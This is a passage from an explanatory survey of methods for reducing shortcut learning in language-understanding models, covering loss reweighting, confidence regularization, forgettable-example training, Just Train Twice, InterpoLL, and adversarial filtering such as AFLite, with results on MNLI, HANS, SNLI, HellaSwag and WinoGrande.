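| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

### How strongly to reweight

The focal loss is equivalent to ordinary training when γ = 0 and to example reweighting when γ = 1. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2. They adapted the loss from one that weights examples by the model's own confidence.

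The choice of γ determines how the cue relates to the label after weighting. Take the earlier case of 100 examples with two labels, where a cue is right 90 times and the bias model gives 0.9 to the label it points to. With example reweighting, the 90 agreeing examples have a total weight of 9 and so do the 10 counterexamples, so the cue no longer predicts the label. With γ = 2, the totals are 0.9 and 8.1. Examples where the cue points to the wrong label now carry 90% of the weight, and the main model can lower its loss by learning the shortcut in reverse.

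Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues nevertheless found that a larger γ helped BERT on HANS, with a bias model built on word overlap.

| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 61.9% |
| Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.0% | 69.3% |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 82.8% | 72.0% |

They chose γ = 3 using HANS itself, so the result in the last row is optimistic. A model that had fully reversed the overlap rule would score about 50%, so any over-correction was much milder than in the arithmetic. Plain reweighting did about as well as γ = 2 in Clark and colleagues' experiments, although it had failed on their Excluder data.

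The focal loss isn't always better than product of experts. On FEVER-Symmetric it gained 7.5 points, against 9.8 for product of experts, and it lost 2.9 points on FEVER. It can also lower a weaker main model's accuracy on the original dataset. InferSent, an older sentence encoder, fell from 84.2% to 73.5% on SNLI, though it rose from 68.9% to 73.1% on the hard part.

*BLIND* (2022) applies the same loss to social bias. Its auxiliary model learns a separate task that indicates bias, rather than the main task, and one version needs no demographic labels.

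### The data that reweighting gives up

For the 100 examples, the weights add up to 18 with example reweighting and to 9 with γ = 2. Amirkhani and Pilehvar object that much of what these methods give up is useful. Their finding about TinyBERT also held for a hypothesis-only bias model. BERT relied on clearly different words from that model in 32% of the MNLI examples that both got right. With either bias model, such examples make up about a fifth of the whole validation set.

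The disagreement also depends on the label. With the hypothesis-only model on MNLI, and with both bias models on FEVER, BERT was more likely to rely on different cues from the bias model when the premise or evidence supported the second sentence. When the two sentences conflicted, it mostly relied on the same cues. Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore suggest reducing the weights less for supported claims. They didn't train a model this way, so they don't show how much accuracy it would recover.

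Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, examined a product-of-experts model that had lost accuracy on MNLI and traced the loss largely to examples that the bias model could solve. Adding the bias model back at test time restored the accuracy on MNLI but also brought back the poor performance on HANS.

### Confidence regularization

Utama and colleagues designed confidence regularization to keep these examples in training. It has four steps:

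1. Fine-tune BERT-base on the whole dataset in the ordinary way. This model is the teacher.
2. Train a bias model on the known cue. Let β be its probability for an example's correct label.
3. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities *t*_j to the power 1 − β and renormalize, so that the target for label *j* is *t*_j^(1−β) / Σ_k *t*_k^(1−β).
4. Train a new BERT-base to match these targets, using cross-entropy.

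When β is close to 1, the target is almost uniform, though the teacher's preferred label still has the highest probability, and when β is close to 0, the teacher's output barely changes. The method has no setting to tune, which matters because most challenge sets have no development data. According to *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), its drawback is that it needs a fully trained teacher, so the whole procedure is hard to run as a single round of training.

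The 100 examples show why flat targets discourage a shortcut. If the teacher always gives 0.95 to the correct label, the target for that label is 0.57 on the 90 agreeing examples and 0.93 on the 10 counterexamples. The target for the label that the cue points to then averages 0.52 over all 100. A model that knew only the cue would do best by predicting 0.52 instead of 0.9, so it would gain almost nothing from the cue.

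Confidence regularization avoided the usual trade-off between accuracy on MNLI and accuracy on HANS. Over five runs, Utama and colleagues found that average accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%. Product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on MNLI's test set. As with other methods, almost all of confidence regularization's gain on HANS came from the subsequence and constituent rules, and accuracy on the lexical overlap rule rose by less than a point.

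Softening the targets helped less against cues in the hypothesis. It raised accuracy on the hard part of MNLI's matched test set from 76.8% to 78.3%, compared with 79.8% for product of experts.

Part of the gain on HANS does not come from the bias model. When Utama and colleagues trained the new BERT on the teacher's output without flattening it, HANS accuracy still rose to 64.4%. Copying a teacher's probabilities, a general way to prevent overconfidence, therefore accounts for 3.3 of the 8 points. The full method also brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, reducing the average gap on MNLI from 9.0 to 5.4 points.

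The method works less well when the bias model is confidently right on most of the training data. On the paraphrase dataset QQP, a bias model that used only word overlap got almost 80% of the training examples right. It was right with a confidence above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% for MNLI. More than half of QQP's targets were therefore nearly flat, and the main model could learn little from them. Accuracy on QQP duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0%, while accuracy on PAWS non-duplicates rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%. Product of experts reached 49.9% on PAWS non-duplicates, but its accuracy on PAWS duplicates fell from 96.9% to 71.0%.

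Utama and colleagues later compared these losses using their weak learner as the bias model. The PAWS column shows F1 on non-duplicates, and the other columns show accuracy.

| Training, with a weak learner as bias model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (no bias model) | 84.5 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 17.6 |
| Example reweighting | 81.4 | 68.6 | 87.2 | 65.6 | 69.9 |
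| Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Confidence regularization | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 | 33.1 |

Confidence regularization kept most of its advantage on MNLI, where it lost 0.6 points and reweighting lost 3.1. On PAWS, it again changed the model much less than reweighting did.

### Examples that a model forgets

A model's mistakes during training can replace a bias model's probabilities. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, call an example forgettable if a model gets it right at some point in training and wrong later, or never gets it right. They identified forgettable examples using a simple model that averages each sentence's word vectors and ignores word order. After five passes through MNLI, 63,390 of the 392,703 training examples were forgettable.

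Counterexamples to dataset shortcuts are common among the forgettable examples. In MNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions contain one of six words such as "not" or "never", compared with 10.4% of other examples. Among the forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%, so these words are barely associated with contradiction.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base twice, first on all the data and then, at a lower learning rate, on only the forgettable examples. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, and accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. A second round on an equal number of random examples raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%, so extra training doesn't explain the gain.

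Some of the improvement on HANS comes from a shift in the best cutoff for BERT's predicted probabilities. Before the second round, BERT could already tell many entailed HANS examples from non-entailed ones, but only with a cutoff far above the usual 0.5. The second round made 0.5 the best cutoff.

The gain also depends on what the simple model can represent. The same BERT did no better on MNLI's hard examples, on a set of stress tests or on an adversarially written NLI dataset. Accuracy on the hard examples rose from 76.5% to 78.0% only when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues took the forgettable examples from a hypothesis-only model, a choice that requires knowing where the cue is.

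### Just Train Twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a model for a limited number of steps and collect the training examples it still gets wrong at the end. They then train a second model from scratch, with each of these examples repeated λ times. If the first model made the predictions in the table of four examples, the examples at 0.95 and 0.60 would count once and those at 0.30 and 0.05 would count λ times.

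The table compares accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos in which the background usually matches the type of bird, and on MNLI, using the negation groups from Sagawa and colleagues. The last row shows the results for their method.

| Training | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.4% | 67.9% | 97.3% | 72.6% |
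| Just Train Twice | 78.6% | 72.6% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| With full cue labels | 81.4% | 77.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Just Train Twice closes three quarters of the gap on Waterbirds but only about half on MNLI, where it also lowers average accuracy by 3.8 points. It does less well on MNLI because the first model gets many ordinary examples wrong there, so only 2.2% of its errors belong to the worst group, compared with 19.1% on Waterbirds.

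The method still needs cue labels for validation. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. A small number can be enough, since the method reached 86.9% with 119 labeled validation photos.

### Wrong labels and too few errors

Like product of experts, methods that favor hard examples also give more influence to mislabeled ones. Suppose a bias model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the true answer on 100 easy examples with two possible labels, and five of the examples are mislabeled. Example reweighting gives the 95 correctly labeled examples a total weight of 4.75, the same as the five mislabeled ones. With the focal loss at γ = 2, the correctly labeled examples have a total weight of 0.24 and the mislabeled ones 4.5, so the main model learns mostly from the errors.

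The share of wrong labels grows as the selected set shrinks. If 2% of MNLI's labels were wrong and no model ever learned them, they would make up 12% of the word-averaging model's forgettable examples and 44% of BERT's, which number only 17,748. This may help explain why BERT reached only 49.6% on MNLI when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained it on its own forgettable examples alone, compared with 74.7% for an equal number of random ones. Starting from a model already trained on all the data largely avoids this problem. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also suspect that noisy labels caused part of the method's drop in QQP accuracy, from 90.9% to 89.0%.

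Even when every label is right, Just Train Twice depends on the first model making some training errors. A network that memorizes its training data makes none, so the method has no examples to repeat and becomes ordinary training. Liu and colleagues prevent this by stopping the first round early. On Waterbirds, the final model did well when the first round lasted 40 to 60 passes and worse when it was much shorter or longer. The set of forgettable examples depends less on when training stops, because an example the model once forgot stays in the set even if the model later memorizes it.

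### Masking influential words

Two methods from 2025 change the input or the network's representation of it. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposes divergence-based regularization, which penalizes a model if removing the most influential words changes its prediction.

They first fine-tune an ordinary BERT and estimate how much each word contributes to its prediction. The three words with the largest contributions in each example are the suspected cues. A small network then predicts the label from BERT's vectors for these three words. The more confident it is compared with its predictions on other examples in the batch, the more likely the method is to mask the words. The loss for the final model is

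cross-entropy on the original + λ · JSD(prediction on the original, prediction on the masked version)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.5%, while HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.6% and accuracy on the hard examples from 77.0% to 78.8%. PAWS accuracy rose from 33.5% to 41.8%, while QQP accuracy fell by 0.3 points. In the reported HANS results, the method ties with example reweighting and scores 0.1 points below another method, although Li and colleagues write that it beats every alternative. Its advantage is that MNLI accuracy doesn't fall.

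Li and colleagues mask influential words only some of the time, because these words can also be real evidence. This did better than always masking them, which scored 67.4% on HANS and 83.9% on MNLI.

However, their measure of how much an example depends on a shortcut is doubtful. The small network was right on 97% of held-out MNLI examples, far above the roughly 55% that hypothesis-only classifiers reach. BERT's vector for a word carries information about the rest of the sentence, and this BERT had already trained on the same examples for 12 passes. The network could probably recover BERT's answer from the vectors for the three words, whether or not the words themselves indicated it.

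### Mixing easy and hard examples

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, found that cues are easier to detect in BERT's internal representation after reweighting or confidence regularization than after ordinary training. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, try to weaken the cues in the representation itself. Their method, InterpoLL, works as follows:

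1. Train TinyBERT on the task. Call the training examples it gets right "majority" examples and the rest "minority" examples.
2. For each majority example *x*_i in a batch, pick a random minority example *x*_j with the same label, and a random number λ between 0 and 0.5.
3. Replace the main model's final vector for *x*_i with (1 − λ)*f*(*x*_i) + λ*f*(*x*_j), where *f* is the network below the output layer.
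4. Compute the ordinary loss from the mixed vector and the shared label. Minority examples keep their own vectors.

Suppose one number in the vector represents high word overlap and another represents whether the premise entails the hypothesis. An ordinary entailed pair might have a 1 for both, while an entailed pair with little overlap might have a 0 for overlap and a 1 for entailment. With λ = 0.25, the mixed vector has 0.75 for overlap and 1 for entailment. Mixing weakens the cue but preserves the evidence that both examples share. Real vectors don't separate features this neatly, but this is the intended effect.

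Korakakis and colleagues ran the older methods in the same setup and averaged the results over five runs of BERT-base. Each cell gives accuracy on the ordinary data, then on the challenge set.

| Training | MNLI / HANS | FEVER / Symmetric | QQP / PAWS | Hours on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 / 62.4 | 88.4 / 55.9 | 90.2 / 33.8 | 4 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 / 69.7 | 86.5 / 61.9 | 89.1 / 51.3 | 6 |
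| Confidence regularization | 84.7 / 71.9 | 87.1 / 62.4 | 89.8 / 52.7 | 7 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1 / 71.8 | 87.1 / 62.3 | 89.3 / 52.5 | 8 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 / 75.6 | 87.8 / 68.7 | 89.8 / 56.9 | 5 |

InterpoLL had the best challenge scores on all three tasks and lost at most 0.6 points on the ordinary data. It also beat last-layer retraining, which refits only the output layer. The choice of the first model made little difference, as HANS accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 75.6% whether that model was TinyBERT, BERT-large or the main model after two passes.

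Mixup, an older technique that mixes random pairs of examples and their labels, achieved about half of the gain on HANS without finding minority examples. It reached 69.3%, and choosing the pairs and keeping λ below 0.5 added another 6.3 points.

Korakakis and colleagues also tested the methods with 5% of the training labels changed to wrong ones. InterpoLL scored 64.8% on MNLI and Just Train Twice scored 36.9%. InterpoLL may have done better because a mislabeled example never supplies more than half of a mixed vector. But ordinary training scored only 41.8%, down from 84.9%. Mislabeling 5% of the examples shouldn't lower accuracy by 43 points, so something else in the setup may have gone wrong.

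The gains carried over to larger models and other architectures. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which read the whole input at once. Decoders such as GPT-2 read from left to right and predict the next word. T5 combines an encoder with a decoder.

| Model | Design | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 74.7 → 80.1 | 45.4 → 60.5 |
| T5-3B | Encoder–decoder | 78.9 → 84.5 | 51.2 → 65.1 |
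| GPT-2 large | Decoder only | 70.8 → 77.4 | 47.5 → 59.6 |

On HANS, GPT-2 large with InterpoLL scored slightly below T5-3B with ordinary training, so the choice of model still matters as much as debiasing. The best PAWS score is below the 69% that a model would get by always answering "non-duplicate". Korakakis and colleagues fine-tuned all of these models as classifiers, and the largest has 3 billion parameters.

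## Removing the examples that are too easy to predict

Adversarial filtering uses a classifier to identify examples that are too easy to predict, then removes or alters them before developers train the main model. Reweighting, by contrast, keeps every example but gives some very little weight. Developers don't need to describe the cue to use filtering, and they can also use it to clean a test set, which changes to training can't do. One version replaces the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, and the other, called AFLite, deletes whole examples.

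### Wrong endings that fool a classifier

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build a dataset of 113,000 questions about everyday events. Each question describes a moment in a video and offers four possible endings. For "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one of the wrong endings is "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll".

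Most right endings come from the video's next caption. Workers asked to invent wrong ones would probably have left cues, as they did in SNLI, so a language model generated 1,023 candidates for each question. The filter then chose among them:

1. Give each question nine of its generated endings.
2. Train a classifier on a random 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other 20%, find generated endings that the classifier ranks below the real one. Replace two of these per question with unused endings that it ranks higher.
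4. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four simple models of style, based on features such as length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Workers then checked the surviving endings and removed any that were gibberish or seemed better than the real one.

The filter seemed to work at first. The fastText program, which reached 67% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, got only 29% on SWAG, where guessing gives 25%. The best model scored 59.2% and people scored 88%. But BERT soon reached 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why by training and testing BERT-Large on versions of SWAG with some of the information missing.

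| What BERT-Large received | Accuracy on SWAG |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words shuffled | 60.4% |

BERT could usually pick out the real ending without knowing what had happened before it. The style models had been too weak to detect the remaining differences, but a stronger classifier alone would not have removed them. When the researchers reran the filter with BERT-Large as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because all of the old language model's endings were too different from real ones. With endings from GPT, a newer model from OpenAI, the accuracy fell below 30%.

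HellaSwag is a dataset of 70,000 questions based on video captions and how-to articles, built using GPT and BERT-Large. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on it, while people scored 95.6%. The HellaSwag paper extrapolated that reaching human level without better algorithms or hardware would take a billion GPU-hours of pre-training.

### AFLite step by step

This method only works if a program can generate new wrong answers. In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) needed to filter sentences that people had already written. In one of their problems, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, and the reader must say who had less time to get ready for school. The paired problem replaces "less" with "more", which changes the answer from Robert to Samuel.

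Their solution was AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, later worked out its theory and applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the data, then discard that 10%.
2. Run this warm-up model on every remaining example and store the vector from its last layer before the output. These vectors, called embeddings, stay fixed from now on.
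3. Pick 50,000 examples at random, train a linear classifier on their embeddings and have it predict the labels of all the others. Do this 64 times, with a new random pick each time.
4. Compute each example's predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but none with a score below 0.75.
6. Return to step 3 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than 10,000 reach 0.75 or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

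Linear classifiers on stored embeddings train quickly, whereas the earlier method has to retrain its whole classifier in every round.

Suppose 133,000 examples are left. Each split then trains on 50,000 and holds out 83,000, so an example falls in the held-out part about 40 times out of 64. Four examples might come out like this:

| Times held out | Correct predictions | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
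| 40 | 38 | 0.95 | Deleted, if among the 10,000 highest |
| 42 | 33 | 0.79 | Deleted, if among the 10,000 highest |
| 39 | 27 | 0.69 | Kept |
| 40 | 4 | 0.10 | Kept |

The classifiers nearly always gave the last example a different label from the one in the dataset. The example could be a counterexample to a cue, or the dataset's label could be wrong.

AFLite works in rounds because deleting examples weakens the cue. In the earlier case of 100 examples with two labels, the cue is right 90 times. A classifier that relies on it gets those 90 right, so they score high and the 10 counterexamples score low. Removing 80 of the 90, which is 80% of the dataset, leaves the cue right 10 times and wrong 10 times, so the classifier can no longer use it.

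### The objective

AFLite approximates an exact problem. Let *D* be the full dataset, *S* the part to keep and *n* its minimum size. The goal is to find the *S* that minimizes

R(*S*) = E_*T* [accuracy on *T* of a classifier trained on *S* without *T*]

where *T* is a random held-out part of *S* and the classifier receives only the embeddings. If R(*S*) is at chance, nothing that such a classifier learns from one part of the data helps it on the rest.

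Solving this exactly is intractable. Computing R for a single *S* means averaging over every possible *T*, and their number grows exponentially with the size of *S*. There are also exponentially many choices of *S*. For example, the number of ways to choose 182,000 examples from SNLI has more than 100,000 digits.

Le Bras and colleagues deal with the first difficulty by rewriting R as an average over examples:

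R(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ_*i* *p*(*i*)

where *p*(*i*) is the probability that a classifier trained without example *i* predicts its label correctly. The 64 random splits give an estimate of each *p*(*i*). For the second difficulty they settle for a greedy search, which deletes the examples that currently contribute most to R. This may miss the best subset, because each deletion changes the scores of the examples that remain.

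### Results on SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI to two sizes. The version meant for training more robust models kept 182,000 of the 550,000 training examples. They trained RoBERTa-large on it and tested the model on the non-entailed examples of HANS, the challenge set on word overlap. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
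|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 examples | 88.4% ± 2.2 | 28.2% ± 3.4 | 21.7% ± 7.1 |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% ± 14.7 | 19.6% ± 5.6 | 13.8% ± 2.9 |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% ± 3.5 | 46.3% ± 6.0 | 38.5% ± 15.2 |

Removing a random two thirds of the data lowered scores on all three rules, while removing the most predictable two thirds raised scores. The clearest improvement over the full data was the 18-point gain on the subsequence rule, since scores on the constituent rule varied widely between runs.

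These results omit the entailed half of HANS, where losses offset much of the gains from several other debiasing methods. Filtering could have the same effect. The filtered data contain many more neutral examples than contradictions, and HANS counts "neutral" as correct on every example in the table, so a model that simply answered "neutral" more often would also have improved.

On other tests, filtering made little difference or did harm. Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.9% on examples that depend on who did what to whom, and from 73.5% to 72.0% on examples with irrelevant text added. It barely changed on examples with typing errors (79.8% and 79.5%). On questions requiring world knowledge, the filtered data beat the full data by 2.1 points, but the random subset beat the filtered data by 2.5. Filtering also didn't make up for the lost data in image recognition. A network trained on a filtered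 40% of the ImageNet photo collection scored 10.4% on a set of unusually hard photos, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the whole collection.

To make a harder benchmark, Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI's training set down to 92,000 examples and filtered the development set too. The training and test data still resemble each other, so scores on this benchmark are in-distribution.

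| | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 for training | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| Human annotators | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" takes RoBERTa's 30-point drop as a sign that its original score was inflated. But the filter itself causes some of the drop, because it deletes the examples that are easiest to classify from RoBERTa's own embeddings. When the filter used embeddings from a much older model, RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the remaining data, a drop of 14 points. This smaller drop is better evidence that the original score was inflated, because that filter was not aimed at RoBERTa.

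### Fairness to the filtering model

A filtered test set can't rank models fairly if the choice of filtering model affects which ones do well. Phang, Chen and colleagues tested for this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 models and four datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. They filtered the validation sets with each model in turn, then scored all 18 on the remaining examples.

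Stronger filtering models generally produced test sets that were harder for all models. After filtering by the strongest, a large version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, no model scored above 45% on MNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Almost every model dropped several places when the filter used the same pre-trained model, except for the weakest models, which already ranked near the bottom.

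Phang and colleagues point out that some reshuffling of the models' ranks is expected, because a few examples can change a model's rank when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. They suggest filtering with several models at once, which would take more computation, and recommend against judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it. The problem seems to have been mild on HellaSwag, since BERT-Large, the model used for filtering, still had the highest score.

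### Valid examples lost, doubtful ones kept

A high predictability score doesn't prove that an example contains a cue. AFLite deleted an SNLI pair whose premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles." The label is correct, and the inference is valid but easy. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove such examples.

In WinoGrande, filtering with AFLite left 12,282 problems, 9,248 of them for training. RoBERTa did no better than chance on the filtered test set when trained on those 9,248, but scored 74.7% on the same test when trained on 10,234 problems drawn at random from a pool that included the deleted ones. The deleted problems therefore taught it something that also worked on problems the filter had kept, either real knowledge or cues that the filter had left in the test set. Sakaguchi and colleagues put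 the deleted problems back into the training set and kept only the development and test sets filtered. RoBERTa reached 79.1% when trained on all 40,938 problems.

Mislabeled examples tend to remain after filtering, just as they gain influence under product of experts and reweighting. Human accuracy was about ten points lower on the filtered data, which could be because of wrong labels or because the examples are hard.

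Five people labeled each validation example. Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the filtering model, the less these people agreed about the examples it left. They agreed strongly about the examples it removed in the first round. Low agreement can mean that the label is wrong or that the sentence is ambiguous or difficult. Phang and colleagues think such examples could still be useful if models had to predict how people's votes divide instead of a single right answer.

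AFLite does remove some examples with wrong labels, though. It deleted an SNLI pair in which the premise describes a dog catching a treat and the hypothesis is "The cat is not catching a treat." The pair is labeled a contradiction, which is doubtful, but the label was easy to predict because "cat" and "not" are both cues to contradiction.

### Cues that survive

It is hard to tell which cues AFLite removes, because it relies on embeddings, which are difficult to interpret. Namjoo and colleagues therefore filter by the six surface features from their audit of benchmarks, such as length and negation. They applied this filter to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, in which each of 790 questions has one true and one false answer. Deleting the pairs that most reinforce these features left 476 questions. The AUC of a classifier using only the six features fell from 0.715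 to 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. The filter can still miss cues that the six features don't capture.

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith asked whether cleaner data lead to less biased models. They reweighted the training examples instead of deleting any, and looked for weights that would make every common word equally associated with each label. For SNLI, that meant balancing 3,866 words at once.

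Such weights can become extreme. The word "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. Each of the 13 would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction for contradictions to make up a third of the total weight. The model would still have only 13 examples from which to learn how "nobody" is used outside contradictions.

The table shows the average difference between the label shares and an even split, before and after reweighting. The figures for two-word sequences compare each sequence's labels with those of the whole dataset, using a sample of 200 sequences.

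| Dataset | Single words | Two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |

Single words became more balanced, but two-word sequences became less balanced. On MNLI, the procedure failed even for single words, where the difference rose from 0.022 to 0.084.

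Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the reweighted data and tested whether it was more accurate when a telltale word appeared with its usual label than with an unusual one. On SNLI and QQP it still was, and the difference was very unlikely to arise by chance (*p*-values of about 10⁻⁵ or less). Networks trained from scratch were biased too, so pre-training can't be the only source of the bias. The researchers suggest that models pick up the word's bias through longer phrases that contain it.

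This is weaker evidence against cleaning data than it first appears. A *p*-value measures the strength of the evidence that some bias exists, not the size of the bias, and the *p*-values became less extreme after reweighting. On QNLI, RoBERTa no longer showed significant bias. The average imbalance in SNLI also fell by only 30%, so it is not surprising that a model would still be biased there. Serrano and colleagues did not test AFLite, which isn't restricted to single words, because embeddings also reflect combinations of words.

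### Balancing everything removes the meaning

Balancing longer phrases as well seems the obvious remedy. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this can't work if taken all the way. They start from Gardner's idea of a competency problem, in which no single word predicts the label, and give a training set of four reviews that meets this standard:

| Review | Label |
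|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label. A model can still fit the data by memorizing the four pairs, and it will then probably classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require each pair of words, such as "very good", to appear equally often as positive and negative, but then the labels would no longer depend on the text. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label.

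There might be a point between these extremes where the cues are gone but the meaning remains. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether such a point exists and whether any algorithm could find it. The chance-level result from WinoGrande's filtered training set suggests that AFLite can filter out too much in practice.

They also doubt that full balance is desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume the recipient is happy. A dataset with as many unhappy recipients as happy ones would keep a model from learning this. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, but readers rely on such assumptions to fill in much of what a text conveys.

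Schwartz and Stanovsky argue only against removing all correlations. They accept that balancing can improve generalization, and the HANS results after AFLite are an example. Filtered SNLI is also far from fully balanced, because a hypothesis-only model still gets 48.5% of it right.

### HellaSwag and WinoGrande since their release

New models overtook all three filtered benchmarks quickly. Schwartz and Stanovsky collected the later scores below from models fine-tuned on each dataset.

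| Benchmark | Best model at release | People | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59% | 88% | 86% (BERT, 2018) |
| HellaSwag | 47% | 96% | 93% (DeBERTa, 2021) |
| WinoGrande | 79% | 94% | 90% (T5, 2020) |

Models took about two years to reach high accuracy on HellaSwag, using far fewer than a billion GPU-hours. General-purpose models now do this without fine-tuning. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters that newer models have long since surpassed, answered about 92% of HellaSwag's questions correctly.

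That score leaves little room for improvement. Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash review all 10,042 validation questions and checked a sample against human judgments. The review found more than one correct ending in 8.0% of the questions and a wrong answer key in 1.1%. At least one wrong ending had a grammatical error or typo in 68.6% of the questions, while the right ending had one in 24.1%. In 85.1%, a wrong ending was utterly implausible, such as one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car.

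Implausible endings are not a defect in themselves, since Zellers and colleagues wanted endings that people would find ridiculous but models would fail to rule out. The filter guaranteed that failure only for the models of 2019. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the context or replaced it with filler text, about 68% of the tested models' predictions stayed the same. From the endings alone, Qwen 2.5 still chose the right one 70% of the time, and OLMo 2, another open model of the same size, did so 50% of the time. Zellers and colleagues had built HellaSwag because BERT could get 75% on SWAG without the context. The context still matters, since it raises Qwen's accuracy by 22 points. Some models may also have memorized the public validation questions, although Chizhov and colleagues argue that flaws in the benchmark are the main cause of the high scores without context.

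Memorization is easier to rule out for WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrases its sentences and finds that models do worse on the new wording. This happens even with Pythia, a family of open models whose training data contain none of the problems. Larger Pythia models do better than smaller ones on the original sentences but not on the paraphrases. They may be using cues in the original wording that AFLite missed, though paraphrasing could also have made the sentences harder by making them less natural.

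## Finding and naming shortcuts automatically

A developer who uses a weak learner or AFLite never finds out which cue the method acted on, and so can't easily tell whether training removed a shortcut or useful evidence. A newer approach is to describe the cue in readable form, check that the model relies on it, and only then try to remove it. UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automates all three steps.

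### Proposing and filtering cues

For MNLI, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it proposes up to five surface patterns and writes each one as a one-line Python test that is true or false for any pair of sentences. For example, one test is true if the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. A second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites any code that doesn't. This produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the program discarded faulty code and near-duplicates.

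The program first uses labels at the next stage, where it looks for associations between tests and labels in 70% of the examples and keeps only those that reappear in the other 30%. It measures the strength of an association by the odds ratio. For example, 53% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, so their odds of contradiction are 0.53/0.47 = 1.13. The odds among the other hypotheses are about 0.39, so the ratio is about 2.9. An association must have a ratio of at least 1.5 and be statistically significant. Unlike the *z*-test on single words, this procedure can find cues that involve both sentences, such as overlap or relative length.

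The program ranks the surviving tests by strength, frequency and how reliably they predict the label, and keeps the top ten.

### Editing the cue out

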